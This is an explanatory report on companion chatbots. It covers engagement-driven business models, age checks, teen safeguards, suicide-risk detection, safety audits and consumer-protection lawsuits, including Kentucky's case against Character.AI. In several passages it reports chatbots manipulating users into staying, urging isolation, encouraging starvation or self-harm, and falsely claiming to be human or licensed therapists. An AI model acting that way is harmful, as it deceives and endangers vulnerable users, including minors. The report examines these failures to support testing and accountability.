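With a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat raises the company's computing costs but brings in no immediate revenue, so the company depends on the user renewing. With advertising, the company can show more ads during that hour, and with in-app credits it can charge for the hour directly. De Freitas and colleagues argue that companies benefit from longer engagement under all three models. The benefit is clearest for advertising and credits, while a subscriber who chats all night may cost the company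 more than the monthly fee.

Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue figures from the company's sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026.

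According to the declaration, the service has about 12 million monthly users, and active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. That is very high for a consumer app. Rijo points out that the declaration does not specify whether the company measured that average before or after it closed open-ended chat to under-18s, a change that began in October 2025.

Heavy use did not make the company profitable. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. That was roughly 58 cents a month for each of its 12 million users, more than the 44 cents of revenue per user in August, even though the monthly computing bill had halved since 2024. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and it announced its bankruptcy filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

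Popularity can be valuable before it produces income. Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A start-up in that position may pursue engagement mainly to impress investors.

The Chinese company MiniMax runs Talkie, known in China as Xingye. According to its share prospectus, MiniMax's consumer products earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Paying users across its AI apps rose from about 119,700 in 2023 to nearly 1.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026) reports that those apps brought in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, or 36.6% of the company's revenue. These totals include other products, such as a video generator, so they don't show how much people spend on Talkie's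 characters.

Some companies charge for intimacy. Replika sold erotic role-play to subscribers until it removed the feature in 2023. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an affection score to Ani, an anime-style girlfriend that it launched in its Grok app in July 2025. The score rose or fell with what the user said, and higher levels unlocked more sexual behaviour and more revealing clothes. Video games use similar levels to reward practice, but a companion's user works towards the character's apparent love and loses that progress by leaving.

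Companies also use notifications to bring back people who have closed the app. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbots to send unprompted follow-up messages. A bot could write within 14 days of a conversation if the user had sent it at least five messages, and it would stop if the user didn't answer the first follow-up. Such limits matter because a company can optimise notifications as it does replies, by predicting which wording and hour will bring someone back. A message such as "I've been thinking about you" may bring back more users than a plain reminder, but it also implies that the character has been waiting.

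### When engagement reflects enjoyment or benefit

Long use of a chatbot is not in itself proof of harm, since people also spend hours on novels, games and friends. Irvine and colleagues assume that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often. That is a reasonable starting point for entertainment, and it fits the survey in which regular users gave enjoyment and curiosity as their main reasons for using a companion.

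Some of the time people spend with companion chatbots may do them good. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because participants felt heard. Over a week of daily sessions, each session brought relief, but the effect did not build up, so a person might have to keep returning to feel better. Frequent use could therefore mean that the product helps, that it fails to help for long, or both.

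In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion app reported better wellbeing than students without one. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide, though a survey cannot establish what would have happened without it. However, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did. Participants had briefly met their human partners beforehand, which may have given those pairs an advantage.

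The farewell experiments help separate enjoyment from pressure as reasons for staying. In De Freitas and colleagues' follow-up, people who received the fear-of-missing-out message stayed longer but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received a neutral goodbye. A user can enjoy an hour with a companion and gain nothing from the extra minute after saying good night, so average satisfaction with an app is weak evidence of whether its goodbyes are fair.

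Shi and colleagues want regulators to separate emotional support from engagement metrics entirely, and to require prompts that encourage users to confide in a friend, relative or professional as well as the chatbot. A ban on rewarding time spent, message counts and return visits would remove the reason to prefer the lonely reply in the worked example. But a ban covering every behavioural signal would also stop companies from learning from users' requests for a different reply, which are one of the easiest ways to reject a bad one.

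## Protecting minors and users in crisis, and testing whether it works

Changing what a company rewards in training affects every conversation. Other safeguards act only when someone opens an account, a chat turns romantic, a user mentions suicide, or a session has gone on for hours. Statutes now require some of these safeguards. Each can miss someone who needs it or restrict someone who doesn't, and companies tend to hear about the second mistake because restricted users complain.

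### Checking age

Age assurance covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. An identity document is harder to fake, but some people have none, and others won't show one to an app where they have shared secrets. Estimating age from a face or account activity requires less from the user but is less accurate.

Facial age estimation software learns from photographs of people of known age to estimate the age of someone in a new photograph. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested this software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), with results updated to August 2025, covers 33 algorithms. On photographs from immigration offices, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. A service for adults can allow for this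 error by setting its pass mark well above 18 and asking anyone who falls below it for further proof of age. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial instead tested products at the age limit, without this buffer.

| Test | Actual age | Pass mark | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanaoka and colleagues | 14 | 25 | 0.1% to 24.6%, depending on the algorithm |
| Hanaoka and colleagues | 17 | 25 | 1.9% to 52.2% |
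| Hanaoka and colleagues | 17 | 28 | 0.5% to 26.3% |
| Age Assurance Technology Trial | 14 | 16 | 59.4% |
| Age Assurance Technology Trial | 15 | 16 | 73.3% |

The Australian figures are averages for six products, because the testers excluded two others that did consistently badly. The products also turned away some people who were old enough, including 13.9% of 16-year-olds and 8.7% of 17-year-olds according to the trial's table, or 8.5% and 2.6% according to its text. The testers recommended a buffer of two or three years.

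A buffer protects more children but inconveniences young adults. The algorithm that wrongly accepted the fewest 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25 also judged 97% of 18-year-olds to be under 25, so nearly all of them would have had to prove their age another way. Error rates also differ widely between groups. One algorithm judged about 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, but no boys of that age born in Eastern Europe. By May 2026 the lowest error rate at a pass mark of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. These tests did not cover disguises or make-up, which a determined teenager may try.

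ChatGPT estimates users' ages from their behaviour, a feature OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. This method needs no camera and can identify a teenager who gave a false date of birth. But at times it misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would put 12 million of them in the adult version.

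The opposite mistake, treating an adult as a minor, is easier to see. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with teenage restrictions and worried about the privacy risk of removing them. To remove the restrictions, an adult sends a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. A 15-year-old who receives the adult version has no reason to complain. Complaints therefore push a company towards a looser check, unless it also measures how often it mistakes minors for adults, for example by running the predictor on accounts whose owners' ages it has confirmed independently.

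### A separate experience for teenagers

Character.AI took the strictest approach. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. Ending open-ended chat removes the risk of content-filter errors in those conversations, but protection then depends entirely on the age check, since a minor who passes as an adult receives the full adult product. Sudden removal can also hurt attached users, as the protests over GPT-4o suggested, so there is a good argument for reducing access gradually.

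OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but changed how the chatbot behaves with them. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teenage version applies stricter rules on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content by default. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT.

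Parental controls reach only some families, because both the parent and the teenager must agree to link their accounts. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary told Ortutay that the teenage version of ChatGPT should be safe without these controls (*Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, 2026). That is the right standard, because teenagers whose parents never set up the controls may have the least help at home. Companies can check whether they meet it by testing unlinked accounts separately.

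### Limits on sexual and romantic content

A content limit begins as a written rule. Staff use the rule to label examples, and the company trains the chatbot or a filter on those labels. The filter can miss a euphemism or wrongly block a question about sex education. If the rule itself is wrong, even a filter that applies it perfectly will allow harm.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Later that month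 Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as discussions of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating.

Meta's original rules allowed its chatbots to reply flirtatiously to a 13-year-old, so such a reply would have passed a test of whether the chatbots followed those rules. Auditors therefore need their own standard, and outsiders need to see the company's rules as well as its test scores.

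OpenAI's rules for under-18s now ban more than sexual role-play. ChatGPT also may not talk to teenagers like a romantic partner, lead them to rely on it emotionally, or suggest that it is conscious or can feel. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. This approach is more promising than a list of forbidden words, because affection can build without any sexual content. But it is harder to enforce, because standard filters often miss harm in how a character treats the user.

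### Detecting suicide risk

A crisis protocol is what a product does when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm. It usually starts with a classifier, a model that gives each message a risk score, and the company chooses the score that triggers a response. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other users it does not flag.

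Even a classifier that does well on both measures will raise mostly false alarms if few users are at risk. If p is the share of users at risk, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

share of alerts that are right = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p))

If 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, show signs of suicidal planning, a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, about 12%, would be correct.

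The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that this share of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for heightened emotional attachment was the same. The share over a whole year would be higher, since different people have crises in different weeks. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in how rare events are measured have large effects on the results. The invented detector, for example, flags 1.13% of users, so a company that counted every alert as a real case would report more than seven times the true figure.

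Results from a test set can mislead for the same reason. If half the conversations in a test involved suicidal users, 99% of this detector's alerts would be right, but on a companion app where 1% of users were at risk, only 48% would be right. A company that buys a classifier therefore has to measure its accuracy on the company's own users.

Classifiers also miss real cases. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. The company was also researching ways to carry a warning from one chat into the next, so that someone who expressed suicidal intent and then opened a new conversation would still get a suitable response. A missed case produces no alert, so a company can find it only by reading a random sample of conversations that the classifier passed, or by learning of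 it from a complaint, a hospital or a lawsuit.

### Matching the response to the error rate

One detector can serve several purposes if the company sets a different threshold for each. The figures below continue the invented example.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users found | Users missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 95% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% | A more careful reply, or a direct question |
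| Medium | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% | Pausing the role-play and offering a crisis line |
| High | 60% | 99.95% | 900 | 600 | 499 | 64% | A human check, then perhaps a message to a parent |

The low threshold suits responses that do little harm when they are wrong. A user writing a sad story loses very little if the chatbot asks whether they are all right. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). An unnecessary switch would also do little harm, since most users would hardly notice it.

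Interrupting a role-play to check on a user's safety spoils the fiction for anyone who was only writing. A platform can limit the disruption by briefly stepping out of the story, asking whether the user is speaking as themselves, and offering to resume if they are not. The interruption fails if the user replies that it's only a story and the character carries on without checking further. It also fails if the platform puts the warning in the character's voice, because the user may take it as part of the plot. Auditors can look for both failures in transcripts.

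A chatbot can offer a user the number of a crisis line, where trained people answer, without disclosing anything about the user to anyone. This is easy to do, but it helps only if the user gets in touch. A number for the wrong country is useless, and users soon start dismissing a card that shows the number every time they mention sadness. Counting how often the card appears shows only how often the system detects a possible crisis. Clicks are slightly better evidence, but they do not show whether anyone answered or whether the user felt safer.

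Notifying a parent can get a teenager help, but a mistaken notification may expose the teenager's private life, or put them in danger if the parent is the source of the trouble. The highest threshold is therefore appropriate for notifying parents, even though it misses 600 of the 1,500 users at risk. Those users should still receive the gentler responses. OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts in limited high-risk situations, and it was adding notifications about eating disorders while restricting how much they reveal. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. If that happened, it would have undermined the safeguard of involving parents.

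A second check can make a serious response more accurate. If a reviewer with the same sensitivity and specificity as the detector, but unrelated mistakes, checked the 11,335 alerts from the medium threshold, they would confirm 1,215 of the real cases and about 100 of the false alarms. About 92% of the confirmed alerts would then be right, but the number of missed users would rise from 150 to 285. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a person may misread the same stories that caused the detector's mistakes.

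The largest companies, however, cannot have people review every alert. With 700 million weekly users, the medium threshold would produce almost eight million alerts a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 16,500 full-time staff. Companies of that size therefore have to respond to most alerts automatically and reserve human review for the most serious ones. A companion app with a million users could review all of its alerts with about 24 people.

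### Breaks

A break reminder shows a message after a long session. ChatGPT has one for all users, including those on its teenage version. Its main weakness is that users can close the message and carry on, so it may have no effect. A company can measure this with the same A/B tests it uses for engagement, by comparing how long people continue with and without the reminder. Quiet hours are stronger because the teenager can't dismiss them, but they require a parent's account to be linked to the teenager's.

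OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The average does little to identify who needs a break, since a few teenagers could use it for hours while most use it for a few minutes. It would be more useful to know what share of teenagers use it for more than two hours a day or after midnight.

The chatbot's replies can also undo a break. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over people. The reply encourages contact with others, then ends with a question about what makes talking to the chatbot easier. The question may help the user reflect, but it also invites another message. A company could train the chatbot to end some of these replies with a suggestion instead of a question.

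### How to test a companion

In the simplest test, a tester sends the chatbot one prompt, such as a statement of suicidal intent, and scores the reply. Anyone can repeat this test and use it to compare products, but it misses failures that appear only later in a chat. Longer conversations can catch those failures, but two testers will take the conversation in different directions, so their results are harder to compare.

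Simulated users are a compromise in which a language model plays a person with a fixed history and vulnerability, and the tester runs that person through the same situations on several products. The tester also has to check the simulation, because the model may refuse to play a suicidal character or slip out of character and sound like an assistant, which makes the test too easy.

Only a test on the real product covers the age check, the filters and the interface. *CompanionSafe* tested language models, so its results do not show what an app built on one of them would allow. Adults posing as teenagers can test the whole product, but their habits may lead an age predictor to classify the account as an adult's. Testers should record separately whether the product classified the account as a minor's and how it behaved once it did.

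How testers score a chatbot's replies matters as much as the conversation they test it with. Ortutay describes tests in which watchdog researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity, then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. A scorer who looked only for a warning would have passed those replies.

Testers need many conversations to find rare failures, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If 1% of conversations go badly wrong, a tester who runs 20 has an 82% chance of seeing no failures, and needs 299 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 15% to 20% after an update, a tester needs about 900 conversations with each version. A company that changes its model or character instructions every few weeks should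 automate these tests, since an audit of an earlier version may no longer apply.

### What audits have found

The most detailed public audit of a companion app is *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, which tested Replika. The researchers created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an eating disorder or an incel identity (incels are an online subculture of men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships). A clinical psychologist reviewed the user descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the users' messages. Another program scored each message for consistency, and Gemini rewrote it up to twice if needed before it went to Replika. Each user first made small talk with a Replika set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend, then went through nine risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

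GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful, but that total seems to include the small talk. The published rates for the scenarios alone work out at about 18%. The differences between scenarios are more informative than either overall figure.

| Simulated user | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
| PTSD | Drinking or taking drugs to cope | 56.2% |
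| Depression | Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Depression | Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression | Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety | All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Replika responded best when the danger was most explicit. When a depressed user withdrew from others, it wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored the user, and only about 5% redirected the conversation or set a boundary. This pattern suggests that its safeguards were built around suicide and do not cover isolation or starvation. But each scenario for the depressed users produced only about 32 replies, and zero failures in 32 replies is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%.

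The audit's labels are uncertain too, because of the same base-rate problem. Its judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 86.8% of the 250 exchanges that the researchers checked. The 13.2% error rate is nearly as large as the harm rate, so if every mistake went in the same direction, the true harm rate could be as low as about 2% or as high as about 28%.

The same test on Character.AI found 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, the other 2026 audit of the site, found at least five harmful instances in 85% to 93% of 20-turn conversations. These results are consistent. If each reply had an independent 35.7% chance of being harmful, 89% of 20-reply conversations would contain five or more harmful replies. The close match is partly luck, because the audits used different simulated users and definitions of harm. Still, it shows that a percentage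 of replies and a percentage of conversations may look far apart even when the chatbot's behaviour is similar.

For Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* (2025), adults posing as teenagers talked to Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. The organisation, working with Stanford psychiatrists, concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Its assessment gives examples and an expert judgement but no failure rate. The examples show that testers could elicit failures without much effort, but they can't show which app was safest or whether a later version improved.

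In *CompanionSafe*, Liao and colleagues found that models with good overall safety scores could still fail on harms specific to companion chatbots, such as manipulation. A platform that chooses its model from a general safety ranking may therefore miss the problems most relevant to its users.

Companies can use private data in their own tests, but outsiders can't easily check the results. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It chose these conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that the updated model was over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Across the mental health tests, the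 clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so every score depends partly on whose judgement the company adopted.

### Tests and ordinary use

An audit deliberately puts a vulnerable person in a risky situation, so it can show how a product responds there but not how often real users get there. Multiplying Replika's 15.2% by its number of users therefore wouldn't give the number of harmful replies. OpenAI tried to address this limitation by estimating failures in real traffic, and reported a 65% fall in substandard replies about suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rate, though, readers cannot tell how many remained.

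Simulated users also don't get bored, call a friend or delete the app. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using the service. Among the rest, 42% described their chatbot as a supportive companion and 41% as a tool or assistant, with some giving both descriptions. A scripted persona in girlfriend mode represents only some of these users. Because no one is hurt when a simulated user receives a harmful reply, an audit cannot establish how many real people would ignore that reply and how many would act on it.

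## Checking what companies say about safety

An audit can show that a chatbot often gives harmful replies, but not that its maker misled anyone, because that also depends on what the company had told people to expect. State attorneys general have based many of their lawsuits against chatbot companies on differences between what the companies said and how their chatbots behaved.

### The law of deceptive practices

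The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and every state has its own consumer protection law. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. If the company aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

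Whether a claim is misleading depends on the overall impression it gives, so a true sentence can mislead if it leaves out something important, and small print seldom corrects a misleading headline. Vague boasts such as "the best chatbot ever", which lawyers call puffery, are usually lawful because no reasonable person relies on them. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim, so a later study does not count. For a health claim, a reasonable basis generally means scientific evidence.

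Unlike someone suing over an injury, a state alleging deception does not have to show that the product was defective or that anyone was hurt. A company that advertises a chatbot as a licensed therapist could be deceiving people even if the chatbot gives only bland, harmless advice. A company could also sell a dangerous product without deceiving anyone if it described the dangers plainly. The rule on omissions is similar to failure to warn, the tort of not telling users about a known risk, except that the rule does not require an injury.

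Many states also ban unfair practices, and harm does matter in those cases. Under the usual federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

### How to check a claim

1. Record the exact words, the date and the place. An advertisement reaches people who are deciding whether to download an app, while few users read the terms of service. Testimony is given under oath, but customers may never hear of it.
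2. Decide what an ordinary user would take the words to promise.
3. Find the evidence the company had when it made the claim, such as test results, complaints and internal messages. Outsiders rarely see these without a lawsuit, an official investigation or a leak.
4. Compare the claim with how the product behaved at that date, not with how it behaves now.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI's maker quotes several safety statements, and they differ a great deal in what they promise.

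| Date | Place | Words | What a user could take from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Podcast interview with co-founder Noam Shazeer | "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed" | A benefit to mental health, though phrased as a prediction |
| Early 2024 | Safety Center, a page on the company's help site | The product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others" | Harmful replies are rare, and the company checks for them |
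| August 2025 | Press comment by chief executive Karandeep Anand on a new social feed | "maintaining a safe environment for all" | Moderation of public posts, perhaps not of private chats |
| October 2025 | Statement by Anand | "We need to keep building the safest AI platform on the planet" | An ambition, close to puffery |

The Safety Center sentence is the most useful to Kentucky because it concerns the chatbots' replies. A single harmful reply would contradict its literal meaning. The company could answer that "should never" expresses a goal, and few parents would expect perfection from any software. Under the more modest reading in the table, Kentucky would need to show that harmful replies were common, or that the company knew of many and left the sentence up.

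### Suitability for an age group

An app store's age rating usually depends on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire about content, though it can look like an independent judgment. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother alleged in her 2024 lawsuit that Apple's store had rated the app 12+ until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. A parent who saw the 12+ rating would reasonably have assumed that sexual role-play was not a normal part of the app. To check the rating, an investigator would need the company's questionnaire answers and chats from young users' accounts from before the change.

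A company can also imply that a product suits children. Kentucky points to chatbots based on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Since users create many of the characters, it matters who published these chatbots and whether the company promoted them.

A safety feature can do less than its name suggests. In March 2025 Character.AI announced "Parental Insights" under a headline about enhanced safety for teenagers. The feature showed parents how long a teenager spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they talked about. According to press coverage that Kentucky cites, a teenager could avoid this monitoring by changing the email address on the account. The company accurately described what the feature did, but a parent who read only the headline could have expected it to do more.

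Character.AI's claim about closing open-ended chat to minors is firmer. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying in January 2026 that the company had removed "the ability for users under 18 in the U.S." to have such chats. No age check is accurate enough to make that literally true. Kentucky alleges that children can still get in with a false date of birth. It also cites a *60 Minutes* broadcast of 7 December 2025, in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-prevention message. These tests may not show that the closure failed, because Kentucky says they came after the October announcement but not whether they came after the closure took effect in late November.

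### Benefit to mental health

Shazeer predicted that Character.AI would help people who were lonely or depressed four months after the app became public. In the same interview, he called the work "experimental science" and compared it to alchemy. Listeners who heard the whole interview would probably have given the health claim less weight. The comparison also suggests that the company had no trial results to support it. Experiments in which companions briefly relieved loneliness came later, and relieving loneliness briefly is not the same as treating depression.

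In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that the app's maker had marketed it with unsupported health claims, misrepresented research and invented testimonials. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC does not have to act on it.

A reader can test such advertising by comparing each promised benefit with the study the company cites for it. The study should have tested the same product on similar people and measured the benefit against a comparison group. For example, a few Replika users said in a survey that the app had kept them from suicide. That survey would support the statement that some users believe Replika helped them, but not an advertisement that it prevents suicide.

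### "Therapists" and "doctors"

A chatbot cannot hold a professional licence, so a claim that it has one is false. People dispute whether users take the claim seriously and who is responsible for it. A user who opens a chat with a doctor from a television series knows it is a joke or a story, but a character called "therapist" that greets people by asking what is troubling them offers something much closer to the real service.

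Users write many of these titles, but the platform decides whether to publish them. Kentucky alleges that in December 2024 Character.AI chose to keep characters that called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors, and to strengthen a notice telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. An investigator should record the character's title, description and greeting, then sincerely ask whether it is licensed and in which state. If it claims to be licensed, the platform's system has generated a new false statement, which the company can't easily blame on the character's author. The title can also attract the people most at risk. In the 2026 audit with simulated suicidal users, the therapist had the worst results of the three Character.AI characters.

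In August 2025, the Texas attorney general accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental health claims, and Kentucky's lawsuit includes a similar allegation. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy about the company's safety and privacy practices. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters presented as psychologists, therapists and doctors, and reports that an investigation by several states had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The notice is not a new lawsuit over those characters, and no court has decided whether the potential violations occurred.

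### The notice that characters are not real

Character.AI displays a notice in every chat saying that the character is not a real person. It revised the notice on 22 October 2024, the day Sewell's mother sued, and announced a more prominent version that December. Kentucky argues that the notice is ineffective because the chatbots insist that they are real.

Whether a character's claims contradict the on-screen notice that it is an AI depends on what the user is asking. In a pirate story, a character that claims to be a pirate deceives nobody. But if a worried 13-year-old stops the story to ask whether a human is typing, and the character says yes, the reply contradicts the notice. The child may well find the reply more convincing, because it answers the question directly, while the notice has been on the screen all along. Kentucky also cites the American Psychological Association's warning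 that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them.

Even if every user believed a notice saying that a character is software, they might still not know that it could encourage self-harm. Kentucky alleges that the company never disclosed risks including the encouragement of self-harm and eating disorders, sexually explicit chat, and manipulation.

A statement's meaning can depend on where it appeared. Kentucky quotes the company's sentence "Characters are good at pretending to be real" as a marketing promise. The sentence comes from a help page for users who suspected they were chatting with a real person, where it reads more like a disclosure. It is still useful to Kentucky, because the company probably would not have written the page unless users were confused.

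### Kentucky v. Character Technologies

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in state court on 8 January 2026. He also sued its founders, Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas whose research on chatbot goodbyes is described above). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first of its kind brought by a state. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards.

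The lawsuit has five counts. Its central allegation is that the company marketed the app as safe and suitable for young people while knowing of many harmful conversations with minors.

| Count | Allegation |
|---|---|
| 1. Unfair and deceptive practices | The company misrepresented the app's safety, hid its risks and used people's data to train its model without consent |
| 2. Children's data | It unfairly collected and profited from what children confided to chatbots |
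| 3. Consumer Data Protection Act | It processes data from children under 13 without verified parental consent |
| 4. Privacy | It violated state privacy statutes and the Kentucky constitution |
| 5. Unjust enrichment | It should give up the money it made through these practices |

Coleman calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous", but none of the five counts is a product liability claim. The state can therefore win on deception without proving a design defect or the cause of any death. It still has to prove harm to win on unfairness.

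Kentucky is seeking a permanent order against misleading practices and $2,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend mostly on how the court counts violations. The Kentucky Lantern reported the penalty as $2,000 per count, which would total only $10,000 for five counts. Coleman says thousands of Kentucky minors use the app. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 5,000 minors, the penalty would be $10 million.

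Kentucky relies on the founders' time at Google to show that they acted wilfully. They worked there on earlier chatbots that Google declined to release over safety concerns. In April 2023 Shazeer said that large companies worried about "launching products that can say anything". This is good evidence that Shazeer knew the replies were unpredictable, but weaker evidence that the founders specifically foresaw that the chatbots would encourage suicide.

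Long passages of the public complaint were originally blacked out. Coleman's office had obtained company documents under its investigative powers and had agreed to keep material marked confidential out of public filings. On 7 October 2026 it filed an unredacted version. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the newly visible chats allegedly took place in 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve for a week or two. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. The filing also contains a March 2025 email in which a user reported to the company's help centre that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

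Horwitz notes that the filing does not give the age of every user in these chats, though Kentucky alleges that at least some were children. The redactions suggest that the chats came from the company's own records, so they are unlikely to have been invented. But readers still need to know whether the users were ordinary customers or testers, what came earlier in each conversation, what the character's instructions said, and how investigators chose these examples.

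Even if the user had provoked the chatbot, the March 2025 email showed the company that its product could produce such a reply. Kentucky alleges that the help centre answered with an automated promise to look into it.

The dates make Kentucky's case harder. The strongest promise, in the Safety Center, comes from a copy archived in February 2024, but the new chats are from 2025. Kentucky must show that the promise was still in force then, or compare the chats with later claims, such as the safety changes announced in December 2024. Sewell's conversations are closer in time to the Safety Center page, since he died in the month it was archived. But Kentucky takes its account of those conversations from his mother's lawsuit, which the company settled in January 2026, so the account remains an allegation.

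A later test does not settle the matter either. Oberoi (2026) tried the app in October 2026 for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* and could not reproduce the behaviour. By then the company had restricted minors' chats and added crisis tools. The safeguards may have improved, or one reporter may have had too few conversations to find a rare failure.

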